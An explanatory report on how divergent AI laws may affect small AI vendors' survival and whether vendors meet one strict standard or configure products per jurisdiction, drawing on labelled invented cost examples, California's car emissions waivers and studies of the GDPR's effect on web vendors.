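# How divergent AI laws affect which AI vendors survive and how compliance is built into models

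## The two questions and the economics behind them

Regulatory fragmentation means that one product falls under different rules in different jurisdictions. Carmakers, chemical companies and website operators have dealt with it for decades, but it is newer to AI vendors, the firms that sell or offer AI models or products built on them. The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024, the governors of California and New York each signed a law on the most powerful models in late 2025, and Illinois has since approved a third, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of such laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Other state laws cover chatbots that talk to children or AI systems that employers use. Congress could override the state laws with a federal one, which lawyers call preemption. But federal legislation had stalled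 as of June while the states continued to regulate, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026).

Divergent AI laws raise two questions. The first is whether they push small vendors out and leave the market to a few large ones. The second is how vendors build compliance into their products. A vendor can adopt a single strictest standard, meeting the most demanding rule everywhere, even for users whose own law doesn't require it. Or it can use per-jurisdiction configuration, so that the product behaves differently depending on where the user is. This choice determines much of the cost of compliance, which might put a small company out of business. There is little direct evidence on AI vendors that folded over compliance costs, so much of the argument has to rely on evidence from older laws and other industries.

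### Two expectations about small vendors

Many people expect a patchwork of AI laws to protect big companies, because a large vendor already has a legal department and a start-up may not. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), states that fifty state regimes make compliance more challenging, "particularly for start-ups", but gives no figure. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* makes the start-up lobby's case, with emphasis on rising costs and bad-faith legal claims. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), an academic paper about customers' lock-in to AI suppliers, mentions in passing that compliance costs can reinforce concentration, citing Engler. These sources may well be right, but none of them measures the effect.

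The opposing expectation rests on the size thresholds in many AI laws, which exempt companies or models below a set level of a measure such as revenue or training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model). CSIS found that US bills on the most powerful models often set these thresholds high enough to exclude most start-ups. S&P Global reported in September 2025 that Colorado's AI Act, since replaced, exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments.

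The laws are also more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests. CSIS lists four duties that recur across the frameworks for powerful models: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks. Some states have also rolled back or narrowed their legislation. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, attributes such changes in Colorado, Utah and Texas to Trump's order. It also describes a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 that would turn the California, New York and Illinois approach into federal law.

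States introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, but Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) called the vast majority harmless, such as those creating committees to study AI. The same post, from January, warned that many substantive bills were pending. Exemptions may also help less than they seem to. S&P Global quoted Morgan Stevens of The App Association, a trade group for small and medium-sized tech companies, who argued that 50 different frameworks would require extensive compliance work even if some were lenient. His claim is about how costs add up, so it can be written as a formula.

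### What ten rulebooks cost

A fixed compliance cost is a cost of obeying a rule that does not grow with the vendor's sales. Reading a statute, writing the documents it requires and designing a test take about the same effort whether a thousand people use the product or a hundred million. Let F be the fixed cost of complying with one jurisdiction's law, N the number of jurisdictions whose laws apply to the vendor, and r the share of the work that the vendor can reuse from one jurisdiction to the next. Then:

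total = F × (1 + (N − 1)(1 − r))

The vendor pays F to comply in the first jurisdiction and F × (1 − r) in each of the other N − 1, where it redoes only the work it can't reuse. Ten laws therefore cost the same as one if all the work can be reused (r = 1), and ten times as much if none can (r = 0).

The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates for real laws. If F = $200,000, N = 10 and r = 0.65, the total is $200,000 × 4.15, or $830,000. That is 16.6% of annual revenue for a vendor with $5 million in revenue and 0.0166% for one with $5 billion.

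Only part of that burden comes from fragmentation. One national law would cost the small vendor $200,000, or 4% of revenue, so the patchwork adds the other 12.6 points. The total also depends heavily on r. It drops to $380,000 at r = 0.9 and climbs to $2 million, or 40% of the small vendor's revenue, at r = 0. A size threshold lowers N for a small vendor, possibly to zero, and convergence between laws raises r. Someone who thinks patchworks crush start-ups and someone who doesn't could therefore agree on the formula and disagree only on the inputs. Even laws that look alike can differ in ways that cost money. CSIS notes that Illinois requires outside evaluation of the most powerful models, while California only requires developers to disclose whether they used it.

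Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* estimates the share of each firm's wage bill that goes to compliance tasks, and finds an inverted U as firm size increases. Firms with around 500 employees spend a share about 47% greater than the smallest firms do, and 18% greater than the largest. The largest firms therefore spend a share roughly a quarter greater than the smallest, whereas the share would fall steadily with size if every cost were fixed and no firm were exempt. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three forces that the researchers think may shape the curve: fixed costs, tiered rules and uneven enforcement. Fixed costs help explain why the share falls from medium firms to large ones. Lighter rules and laxer enforcement for small firms would plausibly explain why it rises first.

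If AI laws work the same way, the vendors most at risk are those that have just outgrown the exemptions, though this inference is tentative.

The measure counts only wages, so it probably understates the burden on a ten-person company that pays an outside law firm, and it omits companies that have already gone out of business.

Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) come closest to testing fragmentation directly in *Regulatory Fragmentation*. They used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, into 100 topics, and measured how widely each topic was spread across federal agencies. They weighted the topics by how much space each company's annual report devotes to them. The 2022 working-paper version set out two rival hypotheses. Companies might gain from having many regulators, by lobbying the friendliest agency and following the loosest rule, or they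 might lose through duplicate and contradictory requirements.

The losses from fragmentation outweighed the gains. Companies facing more fragmentation had higher overheads, lower productivity and profitability, and slower growth. In the published version, fragmentation also deters entry into an industry and makes small firms more likely to exit. Contradiction did more harm than duplication, as the effects were significantly weaker where agencies wrote their documents jointly. This is roughly the damage a low r does in the formula. However, the study covers federal agencies, so applying it to fifty state legislatures is an analogy, and its firm-level measure depends on annual reports, which most start-ups don't publish.

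Small firms can also disappear by being acquired, which bankruptcy statistics don't record. Fich, Griffin and Kalmenovitz (2023), in *Regulatory Burden and M&A Activity*, found that as federal regulation increases, large firms spend more on acquisitions and small firms become more likely to sell, particularly to companies already subject to similar rules.

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for a market's sales. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. Three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the smallest exits and the others pick up its customers in proportion to their size, the shares become 62.5 and 37.5 percent and the index rises to about 5,300.

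The index, however, is a poor measure of how many start-ups fail. If three vendors hold 50, 30 and 19 percent of a market and ten others hold 0.1 percent each, the loss of all ten small vendors raises the index from about 3,761 to about 3,837. Many other things could cause that change, so survival and concentration need separate evidence.

### One strict standard or ten configurations

Suppose the two invented vendors can either configure the product for each of the ten jurisdictions with strict rules or meet the strictest standard everywhere. Each vendor earns 20% of its revenue in those ten jurisdictions and 80% in places without such rules. Configuring the product for each of the ten costs $830,000, as before. Meeting the strictest standard everywhere costs a fixed $300,000 plus 2% of the revenue earned outside the strict jurisdictions. The 2% represents costs that grow with sales, such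 as extra staff to supervise the system or revenue lost when customers leave because the product refuses too much.

| Invented example | Vendor with $5m revenue | Vendor with $5bn revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Configure for ten jurisdictions | $830,000 | $830,000 |
| Strictest standard everywhere | $380,000 | $80.3m |
| Configure, with a second training run | $100.83m | $100.83m |

The small vendor picks the strict standard and the large one configures. With these numbers, configuring becomes the better choice above about $33 million in revenue. The strict standard is cheaper for the large vendor only if configuring requires it to train a second model for $100 million, and even then the second training run pays for itself above about $6.3 billion in revenue.

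In the law review article *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), Frankenreiter makes the same prediction without invented numbers. The cost of applying a strict rule to all customers grows with sales, while the cost of keeping two versions may not, so smaller firms should be more likely to apply the strict rule everywhere. Among firms of similar size, those that earn a larger share of their revenue in the strict jurisdiction should be more likely to do so.

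In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how EU rules might spread, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argue that a market of a few large multinationals is more likely to settle on one standard. They disagree with Frankenreiter less than it seems, because Frankenreiter assumes that the firm stays in the strict jurisdiction, whereas part of their argument is that big firms can afford to stay. They also think a few large firms can more easily converge on the same strategy, so that none undercuts the rest.

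Small vendors should tend to build one strict version and large vendors should tend to configure their models for each jurisdiction, except where a rule affects training. Car emissions rules, privacy law and the AI laws of 2024 to 2026 all test this prediction.

### Where in a model a rule can enter

Whether a rule reaches that far depends on how vendors build models. They first select the data, such as text and images, that the model will learn from. They then train the model on that data, which takes a long and expensive computation. Further training, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses. Vendors add the remaining parts around the model without changing it. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the vendor gives the model before the user's message. An output filter is separate software that checks the model's inputs or answers and blocks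 some of them. The interface comes last and includes labels, menus and age checks.

Different rules affect different stages of building and deploying a model. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required representative datasets for high-risk systems, which affects the first stage. Vendors could implement a ban on some kind of answer through post-training, the system prompt or an output filter. A vendor can meet a duty to tell people they are talking to a machine with one line of text on the screen.

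Siegmann and Anderljung call splitting a product into versions "forking", and in their account the timing of the fork matters most. An early fork happens in the data or the training, while a late one happens in settings, filters or the interface. Their example of a late fork is Tesla, which used a software update to cut back its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe after a 2018 revision of the rules there, but left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

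Early forks are expensive because of duplication cost, the cost of maintaining two products side by side. A vendor normally spreads the cost of one training run over all its customers, and each additional customer costs little. Two models split those customers, along with the user data that would have improved a single product. The vendor can also reuse less of its compliance paperwork, since the documents for one model don't describe the other. The cost of forking at post-training falls somewhere in between. The vendor still has two models to test and update, but Siegmann and Anderljung think duplicating the adjustments made after training could cost much less than retraining the model.

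They reduce the decision to a comparison of profits outside the EU. Selling the EU-compliant product there brings in its revenue minus the compliance costs that grow with sales. Selling a non-compliant product brings in its revenue minus its own costs, the fixed cost of meeting local rules, and the duplication cost. The fixed cost of EU compliance does not affect the comparison, because a vendor that stays in the EU pays it either way.

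That makes the costs that grow with sales crucial, and software can have more of them than people assume. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators. Until machines can do that work, the number of moderators has to grow almost in step with the number of users. A rule that requires human oversight of an AI system could raise costs in the same way, and a vendor would think hard before applying it worldwide.

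Configuration also requires the vendor to work out where each user is, which adds a cost. The vendor can check the user's IP address (the network address of their connection), ask them, or sell through a national app store. How accurate it needs to be depends on the penalty for getting it wrong. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of identifying users' locations to be low and mostly fixed, assuming regulators would accept a good-faith effort. Frankenreiter agrees that technology for locating users has made differentiation feasible for most online services, but adds that telling US states apart could be harder than telling countries apart, which matters a lot for state AI laws.

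Small vendors often have fewer of these options than the diagram shows. A company that builds its product on another company's model inherits whatever the supplier trained in, so it can fork only late, in its own prompts, filters and interface.

### Leaving, and what counts as a California effect

A vendor first decides whether to stay in a market at all. Siegmann and Anderljung's decision tree puts this choice before the choice between one product and several. Leaving can mean closing the business in a jurisdiction or just geoblocking, which is switching off a feature or service for users in certain places.

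In the invented example, the small vendor has $1 million a year in revenue from the strict jurisdictions, and its cheapest way to comply costs $380,000. If its margin there before compliance is below 38 percent, it is better off leaving. The large vendor has $1 billion in revenue there and can comply for $830,000, so it would leave only if its margin were under a tenth of one percent. The small vendor might survive elsewhere, but customers in the strict jurisdictions would have fewer vendors to choose from, so concentration could rise there even if no vendor goes out of business.

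Frankenreiter illustrates the options with a fictional company that makes plastic widgets and sells them in two neighbouring jurisdictions. One jurisdiction passes a law that requires steel widgets, which cost more. The company can make steel widgets for that market and plastic ones for the other, leave the strict market, or switch to steel for everybody because running two production lines costs too much. Frankenreiter calls this last option a cost-based California effect, in which the cost of treating customers differently pushes the firm to follow the strictest rule everywhere.

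People often use "California effect" more loosely than this, for any spread of a strict jurisdiction's standard beyond its borders. With EU rules they call it the Brussels effect, de facto when firms apply the rules elsewhere by choice and de jure when other governments copy them. This loose usage causes confusion because different causes can produce the same outcome. A firm might sell steel widgets everywhere because customers will pay more for them or because it wants a reputation for safety, which Frankenreiter classes as voluntary compliance. Or the second jurisdiction might pass the same law, which is diffusion of laws and leaves the firm no choice. David Vogel, whose 1995 book *Trading Up* is usually credited with the term, described something closer to diffusion, in which companies that already met a strict standard lobbied other jurisdictions to adopt it.

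The distinction affects who pays and who decides. Under a cost-based effect, customers in the lenient jurisdiction may pay more for a protection they didn't want and their legislature never voted for. Under voluntary compliance, they pay because they value the protection, and the firm can more easily drop it if they stop valuing it. A legislature that copies a law could have written a different one. Because a vendor might also choose a single worldwide policy voluntarily, such a policy is weak evidence for a cost-based effect without evidence that separate versions would have cost more. Frankenreiter looked for such evidence in website privacy policies after the EU's 2018 data protection law and mostly did not find it.

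Sometimes laws nest, so that a product that satisfies the strictest one also satisfies the others. Often they only overlap, and the "strictest standard" is then the combination of all their requirements, which can grow whenever another legislature adds one. In that case, the $300,000 in the invented example would rise with each new law. If two laws contradict each other outright, no single product is legal in both places, and the vendor has to configure its product for each place or leave one of them.

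## Car emissions: California's rules and the rest of the United States

Carmakers in the United States have worked under two sets of emission rules, one federal and one Californian, since the late 1960s. The industry therefore has a long record of choosing between one product that meets the stricter rules and several versions.

### The waiver and the limit of two standards

California began statewide work on car pollution in 1957. Congress first regulated vehicle emissions in 1965, but the law did not expressly override state rules, and carmakers soon faced the prospect of a different standard in every state. A federal appeals court later called this prospect an "anarchic patchwork". Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia repeated the phrase in a September 2026 opinion in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*.

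In 1967, before a patchwork of state rules had really formed, Congress overrode state emission standards for new vehicles because it recognised that many different standards could make vehicle markets inefficient, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). It exempted California, which had unusually bad air and a ten-year head start. Senator George Murphy of California told colleagues that the state would act as "a testing agent" for the whole country.

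California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use the exemption. It first has to determine that its standards, taken together, protect health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. EPA can then refuse only if that determination is arbitrary, if California doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards conflict with the section of the Clean Air Act that governs federal limits. EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and has refused only one in full.

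In 1977 Congress allowed other states to adopt California's standards, provided that they copied them exactly and gave manufacturers two years' notice. A new car therefore has to meet either the federal standards or California's. In the cost formula from the previous section, N can't exceed 2, so even a carmaker that can reuse none of its work pays at most twice the cost of meeting one standard. AI vendors have no such limit, since any of the fifty states can write its own AI law unless Congress stops it.

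California's standards come in several packages, which states adopt separately, so the country doesn't divide neatly between two rulebooks. DieselNet's *USA*, a reference guide to emission standards, lists Colorado as adopting the limits on smog-forming pollutants from model year 2022, the older zero-emission sales requirement from 2023 and the newer package from 2027. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which writes them, estimated that the states following its standards accounted for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles.

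### From California cars to one national design

For years many carmakers met the two standards by making two versions of the same model, a "California car" and a "49-state car". The versions typically shared a body and most of an engine but differed in emissions equipment and tuning, which makes this a fairly late fork in the previous section's terms. Counts of the models made in two versions are hard to find, and the deals carmakers made with regulators are better evidence of why they gave up the practice.

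California tightened its standards in 1990 with its low-emission vehicle (LEV) programme. Honda was the first to meet the LEV standard, with its Civic in 1996, according to a timeline by CARB (2026). By then the "49-state" label was out of date, because New York had also adopted California's standards. It had done so by 1993, when its car dealers were fighting the state's environmental regulator in court. Other northeastern states with smog problems could do the same.

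In June 1997, EPA issued a rule setting up National LEV, a programme in which carmakers could volunteer for tailpipe limits stricter than the agency had the power to impose. One aim was to let them "design and test vehicles to one set of standards nationwide". EPA (1998) explained in a follow-up rule the next January that the carmakers had said they would join only if the northeastern states also made binding commitments to the programme. Once in force, the limits would bind carmakers who joined like any other federal standard.

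The deal went through, and the cleaner cars reached the Northeast with model year 1999 and the rest of the country with model year 2001. Federal standards called Tier 2 then replaced National LEV. They sorted cars into categories by how much they polluted, and one category was equivalent to California's next standard, LEV II, which applied from 2004.

This was a California effect in the loose sense that a strict state standard spread to the whole country, but it is poor evidence that the cost of keeping two designs caused the spread. If keeping two designs had cost more than selling the strict car everywhere, carmakers would have sold it everywhere without asking the northeastern states for anything. They may have been bluffing to win a concession, but it seems more likely that the strict car made sense in all fifty states only if they also got a single standard they could plan around for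 several years.

The number of adopting states probably mattered as well, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year, the cleaner equipment adds $100 to the cost of each, and maintaining a second version costs $70 million a year in engineering, testing and stock. If only California requires the cleaner car, and 10% of the cars are sold there, fitting the equipment to the other 900,000 would cost $90 million, so making two versions is cheaper. If states with 39.7% of sales require it, equipping the remaining cars would cost $60.3 million, so making one version is cheaper. One version becomes the cheaper choice once the states requiring the equipment account for more than 30% of sales.

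In 2009 the Obama administration, the carmakers and California reached a second national agreement on greenhouse gases. Federal limits would apply from model year 2012, and California would accept cars that met them.

A third round of deals followed when the national bargain broke down. In September 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew parts of a waiver that EPA had granted in 2013. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen signed separate agreements with California to keep cutting emissions anyway. They had already invested in updating their fleets and saw growing demand for electric vehicles. Frankenreiter would class this as voluntary compliance. It also shows that products can be slow to change after a rule ends, since a carmaker that has paid for a new engine has little reason to go back to the old one.

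### What Vogel argued

The argument in David Vogel's *Trading Up* is about lobbying, although people often cite the book for the idea that carmakers sold the California car everywhere because one design was cheaper than two. Frankenreiter points out in a footnote that Vogel never suggested California's rules led carmakers to redesign cars for states without similar rules. Another footnote by Frankenreiter cites some of the same pages for the claim that Californian standards influenced car design across the United States and in other countries. Both footnotes can be right if car designs changed in those places because their laws changed.

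Vogel's best-known example is the German carmakers. They were already building cleaner cars for American buyers, and they backed stricter limits in the European Community against French and Italian rivals that sold mostly small cars at home. A company that has already paid the fixed cost of complying with a rule gains if its competitors have to pay it too.

The American record supports part of this argument. In the National LEV talks, the carmakers wanted uniformity and accepted stricter standards to get it. But in the fight over California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, some of them wanted neither uniformity nor strict standards. Toyota, General Motors and others lobbied for relief from California's rules, according to Shepardson's (2026) Reuters report, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*.

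The difference may depend on whether a rule's costs are one-off or recurring. A cleaner exhaust system is largely a one-off engineering problem, and a company that has solved it can support applying the rule everywhere. A sales quota that rises every year keeps adding costs, because the company has to find more buyers for electric cars each time. If so, large AI vendors would be more likely to lobby for wider adoption of rules they have already met with one-off work, such as publishing a safety framework, than of rules that require more staff as they gain users.

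### How clean cars in one state allow dirty cars in another

A strict state rule can change what firms sell in that state but have little effect nationally. Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2009), in *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations*, studied a plan by 14 states to adopt California's "Pavley" limits on greenhouse gases per mile. Burning a gallon of petrol releases a roughly fixed amount of carbon dioxide, so a limit on emissions per mile in effect sets a minimum number of miles per gallon. In a handout, Goulder and colleagues describe the states as committing to their own, tougher fuel-economy standard.

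However, a federal fuel-economy standard, known as CAFE (corporate average fuel economy), already applied to each carmaker's average across the country. Selling efficient cars in the strict states lowers a carmaker's average fuel use per mile, which leaves it room to sell less efficient cars elsewhere.

Invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. Suppose the federal standard allows an average of 4.0 gallons per 100 miles, and a carmaker just meets it. It sells 40% of its cars in the strict states, which now demand 3.4 gallons. Its cars in the other states can then use x gallons, where:

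0.4 × 3.4 + 0.6 × x = 4.0

This gives x = 4.4. Cars in the strict states improve from 25 to about 29 miles per gallon, cars elsewhere get worse, from 25 to about 23, and the national average stays the same. Economists call this leakage, and here it is 100%. A carmaker that comfortably beats the federal standard would behave differently, because the federal limit wasn't restraining its sales.

Goulder and colleagues simulated the car market, including used cars, over several years. In their 2009 working paper, leakage offset 70 to 80% of the emissions cuts from new cars in the adopting states. The 2012 published version reports that emissions from used cars also rise, and that each ton of emissions avoided costs about twice as much once the model counts these offsets. An earlier draft found that leakage fell only slightly when better technology prompted by the strict states' rules spread to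 other states, because a better engine used everywhere also helps a carmaker meet the federal average and leaves it more room to sell heavy cars.

These figures come from simulating a plan that the 2009 national agreement largely superseded. But the effect is hard to avoid wherever a state rule operates within a binding federal average. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, describes California's electric-vehicle quotas as nested within federal standards in the same way.

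Leakage of this kind depends on averaging. A law that sets a duty for each AI model, or for each company that offers one, does not let a vendor be less strict in Texas because it was stricter in California. Still, counting the strict versions sold in strict states is a bad way to measure what an AI law achieved, because a firm may change what it sells in the other states at the same time.

### Small carmakers

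There is little evidence on whether separate California and federal standards hurt small carmakers. The clearest fact is that California's first greenhouse-gas standards, for which EPA granted a waiver in 2009, covered large manufacturers from model year 2009 but exempted small and intermediate ones until model year 2016. The exemption spared the smaller firms seven years of compliance work, and by the time they had to comply, they could probably buy parts that suppliers had developed for the large ones.

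California's zero-emission rules also created a market in credits, in which a carmaker that sells too few clean cars can buy credits from one that sells more than it must. A small firm could benefit as either a buyer or a seller. Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, about $11 million, in early 2013, and would have made a loss without the roughly $68 million of credits it sold that quarter. A strict state rule therefore moved money from large incumbents to a start-up, whereas people usually argue that a patchwork of state rules favors incumbents. Tesla is unusual, however, because it made only electric cars and so met the rule without extra effort.

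Small carmakers have disappeared since 1967, including American Motors, the last sizeable independent, which Chrysler bought in 1987 after years of losses. But carmaking requires factories and dealers on a scale that drives out small firms whatever the emissions rules are. To attribute an exit to California's standards, a researcher would have to compare otherwise similar firms that did and didn't sell there.

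### Congress and the waivers since 2025

The two-standard system depends on EPA granting waivers and on the waivers lasting. In February 2025 the agency relabelled three waivers as rules and sent them to Congress, so that Congress could cancel them under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act lets Congress cancel an agency's rule by a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes. It also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule later unless Congress passes a law to allow it. EPA had always treated a waiver as an order concerning one state, which falls outside the act.

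The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, concluded that the waivers were not rules, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. Both chambers voted to cancel the waivers anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025. The repeal covered the 2035 end date for new petrol cars, a rising quota for zero-emission trucks and a rule on nitrogen oxides, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attempts To Catch a "Waive"* (2025).

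California and ten other states sued the same day. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said some of their claims faced "a significant challenge" (Atkins 2026, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*). In July an appeals court ruled that three trade groups representing carmakers or dealers had a right to join the case (Climate Litigation Database, *California v. United States*). The suit was still pending in mid-September.

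In June 2026, EPA sent Congress four more waivers, granted between 2009 and 2024, arguing that earlier administrations should have submitted them. Judge Howell blocked the submission on September 2. EPA had claimed both that it had reclassified the waivers as rules and that it had only sent Congress a report, and Howell found the two explanations irreconcilable. The administration appealed on September 15, according to Shepardson.

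EPA has also repealed all federal greenhouse-gas limits on vehicles, and health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court in February 2026 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*). The four waivers before Congress include those that allow California to set its own greenhouse-gas limits for cars. If Congress cancels those too, carmakers could have no federal or state greenhouse-gas limits to meet, which would end the fragmentation in those rules.

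Repeated changes to California's waiver may be worse for a carmaker than having two standards. EPA granted the 2013 waiver, withdrew part of it in 2019, restored it in 2022 and sent it to Congress for cancellation in 2026. Engineers working on a car during those years had to guess which rules would apply when it went on sale. The two years' notice that states must give before adopting a standard doesn't protect against this, because it doesn't apply when the federal government removes one.

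### Where cars differ from software

A carmaker that sells a second version of a car has to engineer, test and certify it, build it without disrupting the main line and keep separate stock for dealers. An AI vendor avoids these costs if its versions diverge late, through configuration of a shared system. Carmakers sold two versions for years despite the costs, so software vendors should be even more willing to configure separate versions wherever a late change is enough to comply. They could need many more than two versions, however, if state laws keep diverging.

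Software is also easier to change after the sale than a car. A vendor can loosen a filter the day a law stops applying, whereas a carmaker is stuck for years with designs it has already paid for. Lasting voluntary compliance like that which followed the 2019 withdrawal of California's waiver is therefore less likely in AI, except for behaviour that the vendor has trained into the model.

A state can tell where a car is sold far more easily than where a chatbot is used. Dealers in a state that follows California's rules can sell only new cars certified to those standards, and residents can register only those new cars, so the state checks compliance when it issues the number plates. Chatbots used in a browser need no such registration, so the vendor has to work out which state each user is in, and the user can mislead it. Websites already had this problem in 2018, when the EU's data protection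 law forced thousands of them to decide which visitors to treat as European.

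## The GDPR: web vendors and websites after 2018

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and national regulators could enforce it from May 25, 2018. Personal data includes the identifiers in cookies, the small files a website stores to recognise a visitor's browser. A company needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, before it collects, uses or shares personal data. It must also let people see, correct, delete and move the data it holds about them. The law covers any company that targets people in the EU, wherever it is based, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual revenue.

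The GDPR reduced legal fragmentation within the EU, at least on paper, because it replaced the national laws through which member states had applied a 1995 directive with a single regulation. But it widened the gap between Europe and the United States, which had no comparable federal law. Research on the GDPR therefore measures the effects of one strict law alongside laxer ones, and it is weaker evidence about the effects of fifty different state laws.

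### Fewer vendors, and a larger share for Google and Facebook

Most websites rely on outside companies for advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media buttons. When someone opens a page, their browser also contacts these companies' servers, so researchers can count a site's suppliers by watching the browser's traffic. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) used this method to track these suppliers, which they call web technology vendors, through 2018.

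The researchers took the 2,000 most visited websites in each of the 28 EU countries, the US, Canada and the world as a whole. Removing overlaps left about 28,000 sites, of which they scanned 27,303. A program opened each homepage through a connection that appeared to come from France, once just before the deadline and 13 more times up to early December. They compared each site with itself over time, so fixed differences between sites could not drive the results.

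The average site used 14.5 vendors before the deadline and 12.4 a week later, a fall of 15%. About three quarters of the drop came within days of May 25, which suggests most sites waited until the last minute.

The losses were uneven. Johnson and colleagues defined a vendor's market share as its share of all links between sites and vendors, and used those shares to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index rose 17% in a week, from 146 to 171, and the increase was largest in advertising. Both figures are far below 2,500, the level at which US regulators then called a market highly concentrated, partly because sites use many vendors at once and partly because the calculation pools advertising, hosting and everything else into one market. The change is therefore more informative than the level.

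| Type of vendor | Vendors per site after one week | Concentration index, before and after one week | Index at end of 2018, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | about −15% | 146 → 171 | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | 348 → 436 | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | 1,892 → 1,936 | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | 4,116 → 4,355 | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | 4,251 → 4,412 | −3.6% |

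Google and Facebook account for the whole rise. Google's products went from 28.8% of all links to 31.9% in one week, and Facebook went from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without the two companies, the index fell slightly. When a site that used both Google's ad platform and a rival dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook both lost customers, but proportionally fewer than their rivals did. The share of sites that used Facebook, for example, fell from 49.8% to 45.0%.

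### Why websites kept the large vendors

Economists had expected privacy law to favor large firms because people more readily consent to a company they know. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing sites that used consent software, about 14% of the sample, with the rest. The index rose by 25 points in both groups. Another study they cite found that none of 1,000 popular European sites listed its vendors on the first consent screen, so visitors could hardly have been choosing between vendors, and the websites chose them instead.

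Legal risk is the more likely reason, because the index rose 19.3% among vendors that probably handled personal data and only 5.6% among those that probably didn't. The researchers speculate that sites preferred large vendors because those vendors offered a better product or better compliance. If compliance mattered, a small vendor can lose business under a strict law even when it can afford to comply, because its customers worry about their own liability. AI vendors that sell to banks or hospitals could face the same problem.

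An earlier draft, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), contained a formal model of the mechanism, which the 2022 version leaves out. A website's expected profit in the model is:

(1 − φ − 0.04α) × revenue − payments to vendors

Here φ is the share of revenue that the site spends on the goods it sells, which is about zero for a news site that lives on advertising. α is the site's estimate of the probability that it breaks the law and gets fined, and 0.04 is the maximum fine as a share of revenue. The threat of a fine therefore works like a tax on the revenue a vendor brings in. Suppose a vendor charges a news site $100 and earns it $102. The site keeps the vendor if it sees no risk, but if it is certain of a fine, it counts only 96% of the revenue, or $97.92, and drops the vendor. It would still keep a vendor that earned it $150 for the same price. In the model, vendors with high costs exit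 first, so the number of vendors falls and concentration rises.

The model predicts the right direction but doesn't easily explain the size of the change. Even if a fine were certain, it would reduce a vendor's value to a news site by only 4%, which is too little to explain a 15% cut unless many vendors were barely worth their price. Sites probably also believed that using fewer vendors would make a fine less likely. The formula leaves that out because α doesn't depend on how many vendors a site uses.

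Surprisingly, sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were nearly all European. The size of the fine may explain this. A hypothetical site with $10 million in annual revenue, 5% of it from Europe, faces a maximum fine of $400,000 against $500,000 in European revenue. A site of the same size that earns 95% of its revenue in Europe faces the same maximum fine but has $9.5 million to protect, so it has more reason to accept some risk.

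A few companies in the first position left. The Chicago Tribune and the Los Angeles Times blocked European visitors, and their vendor counts fell from 55 and 63 to one each. But geoblocking was rare among popular sites. Johnson and colleagues found it on only 42 of the 27,303 sites in their sample.

### The rebound, and what the data cannot identify

By December 2018 the average site used as many vendors as before the deadline, and the overall index was back within 1% of its old level. The main exception was advertising, the category regulators had criticised most, with 6.3% fewer vendors per site and an index 6.3% higher.

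Most dropped vendors did not get their customers back in the recovery. Sites cut about 91,000 links to vendors in the first week, and only 32% of these had reappeared by the end of the year. The rest of the growth came from sites connecting to vendors they hadn't used before. A vendor that lost a tenth of its clients in May could still be missing most of them in December, even though the totals looked normal.

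The reasons for the rebound are unclear. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR, and if that growth continued, it would explain about a fifth of the rebound. Johnson and colleagues attribute only 1.4% of the rebound to the spread of consent software. They suspect weak enforcement also mattered, since regulators issued no major fines in this industry until December 2020, when the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national regulators said they lacked the staff, money or technology to do their job.

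The design's main weakness is the lack of a control group. The GDPR affected websites everywhere, and sites outside Europe sometimes changed how they treated all visitors, so no group was clearly unaffected. The study also has only one scan from before the deadline. A sudden fall within days of the deadline is hard to attribute to anything else, but many other things changed between May and December. The first-week estimates are therefore more credible as effects of the law than the year-end ones.

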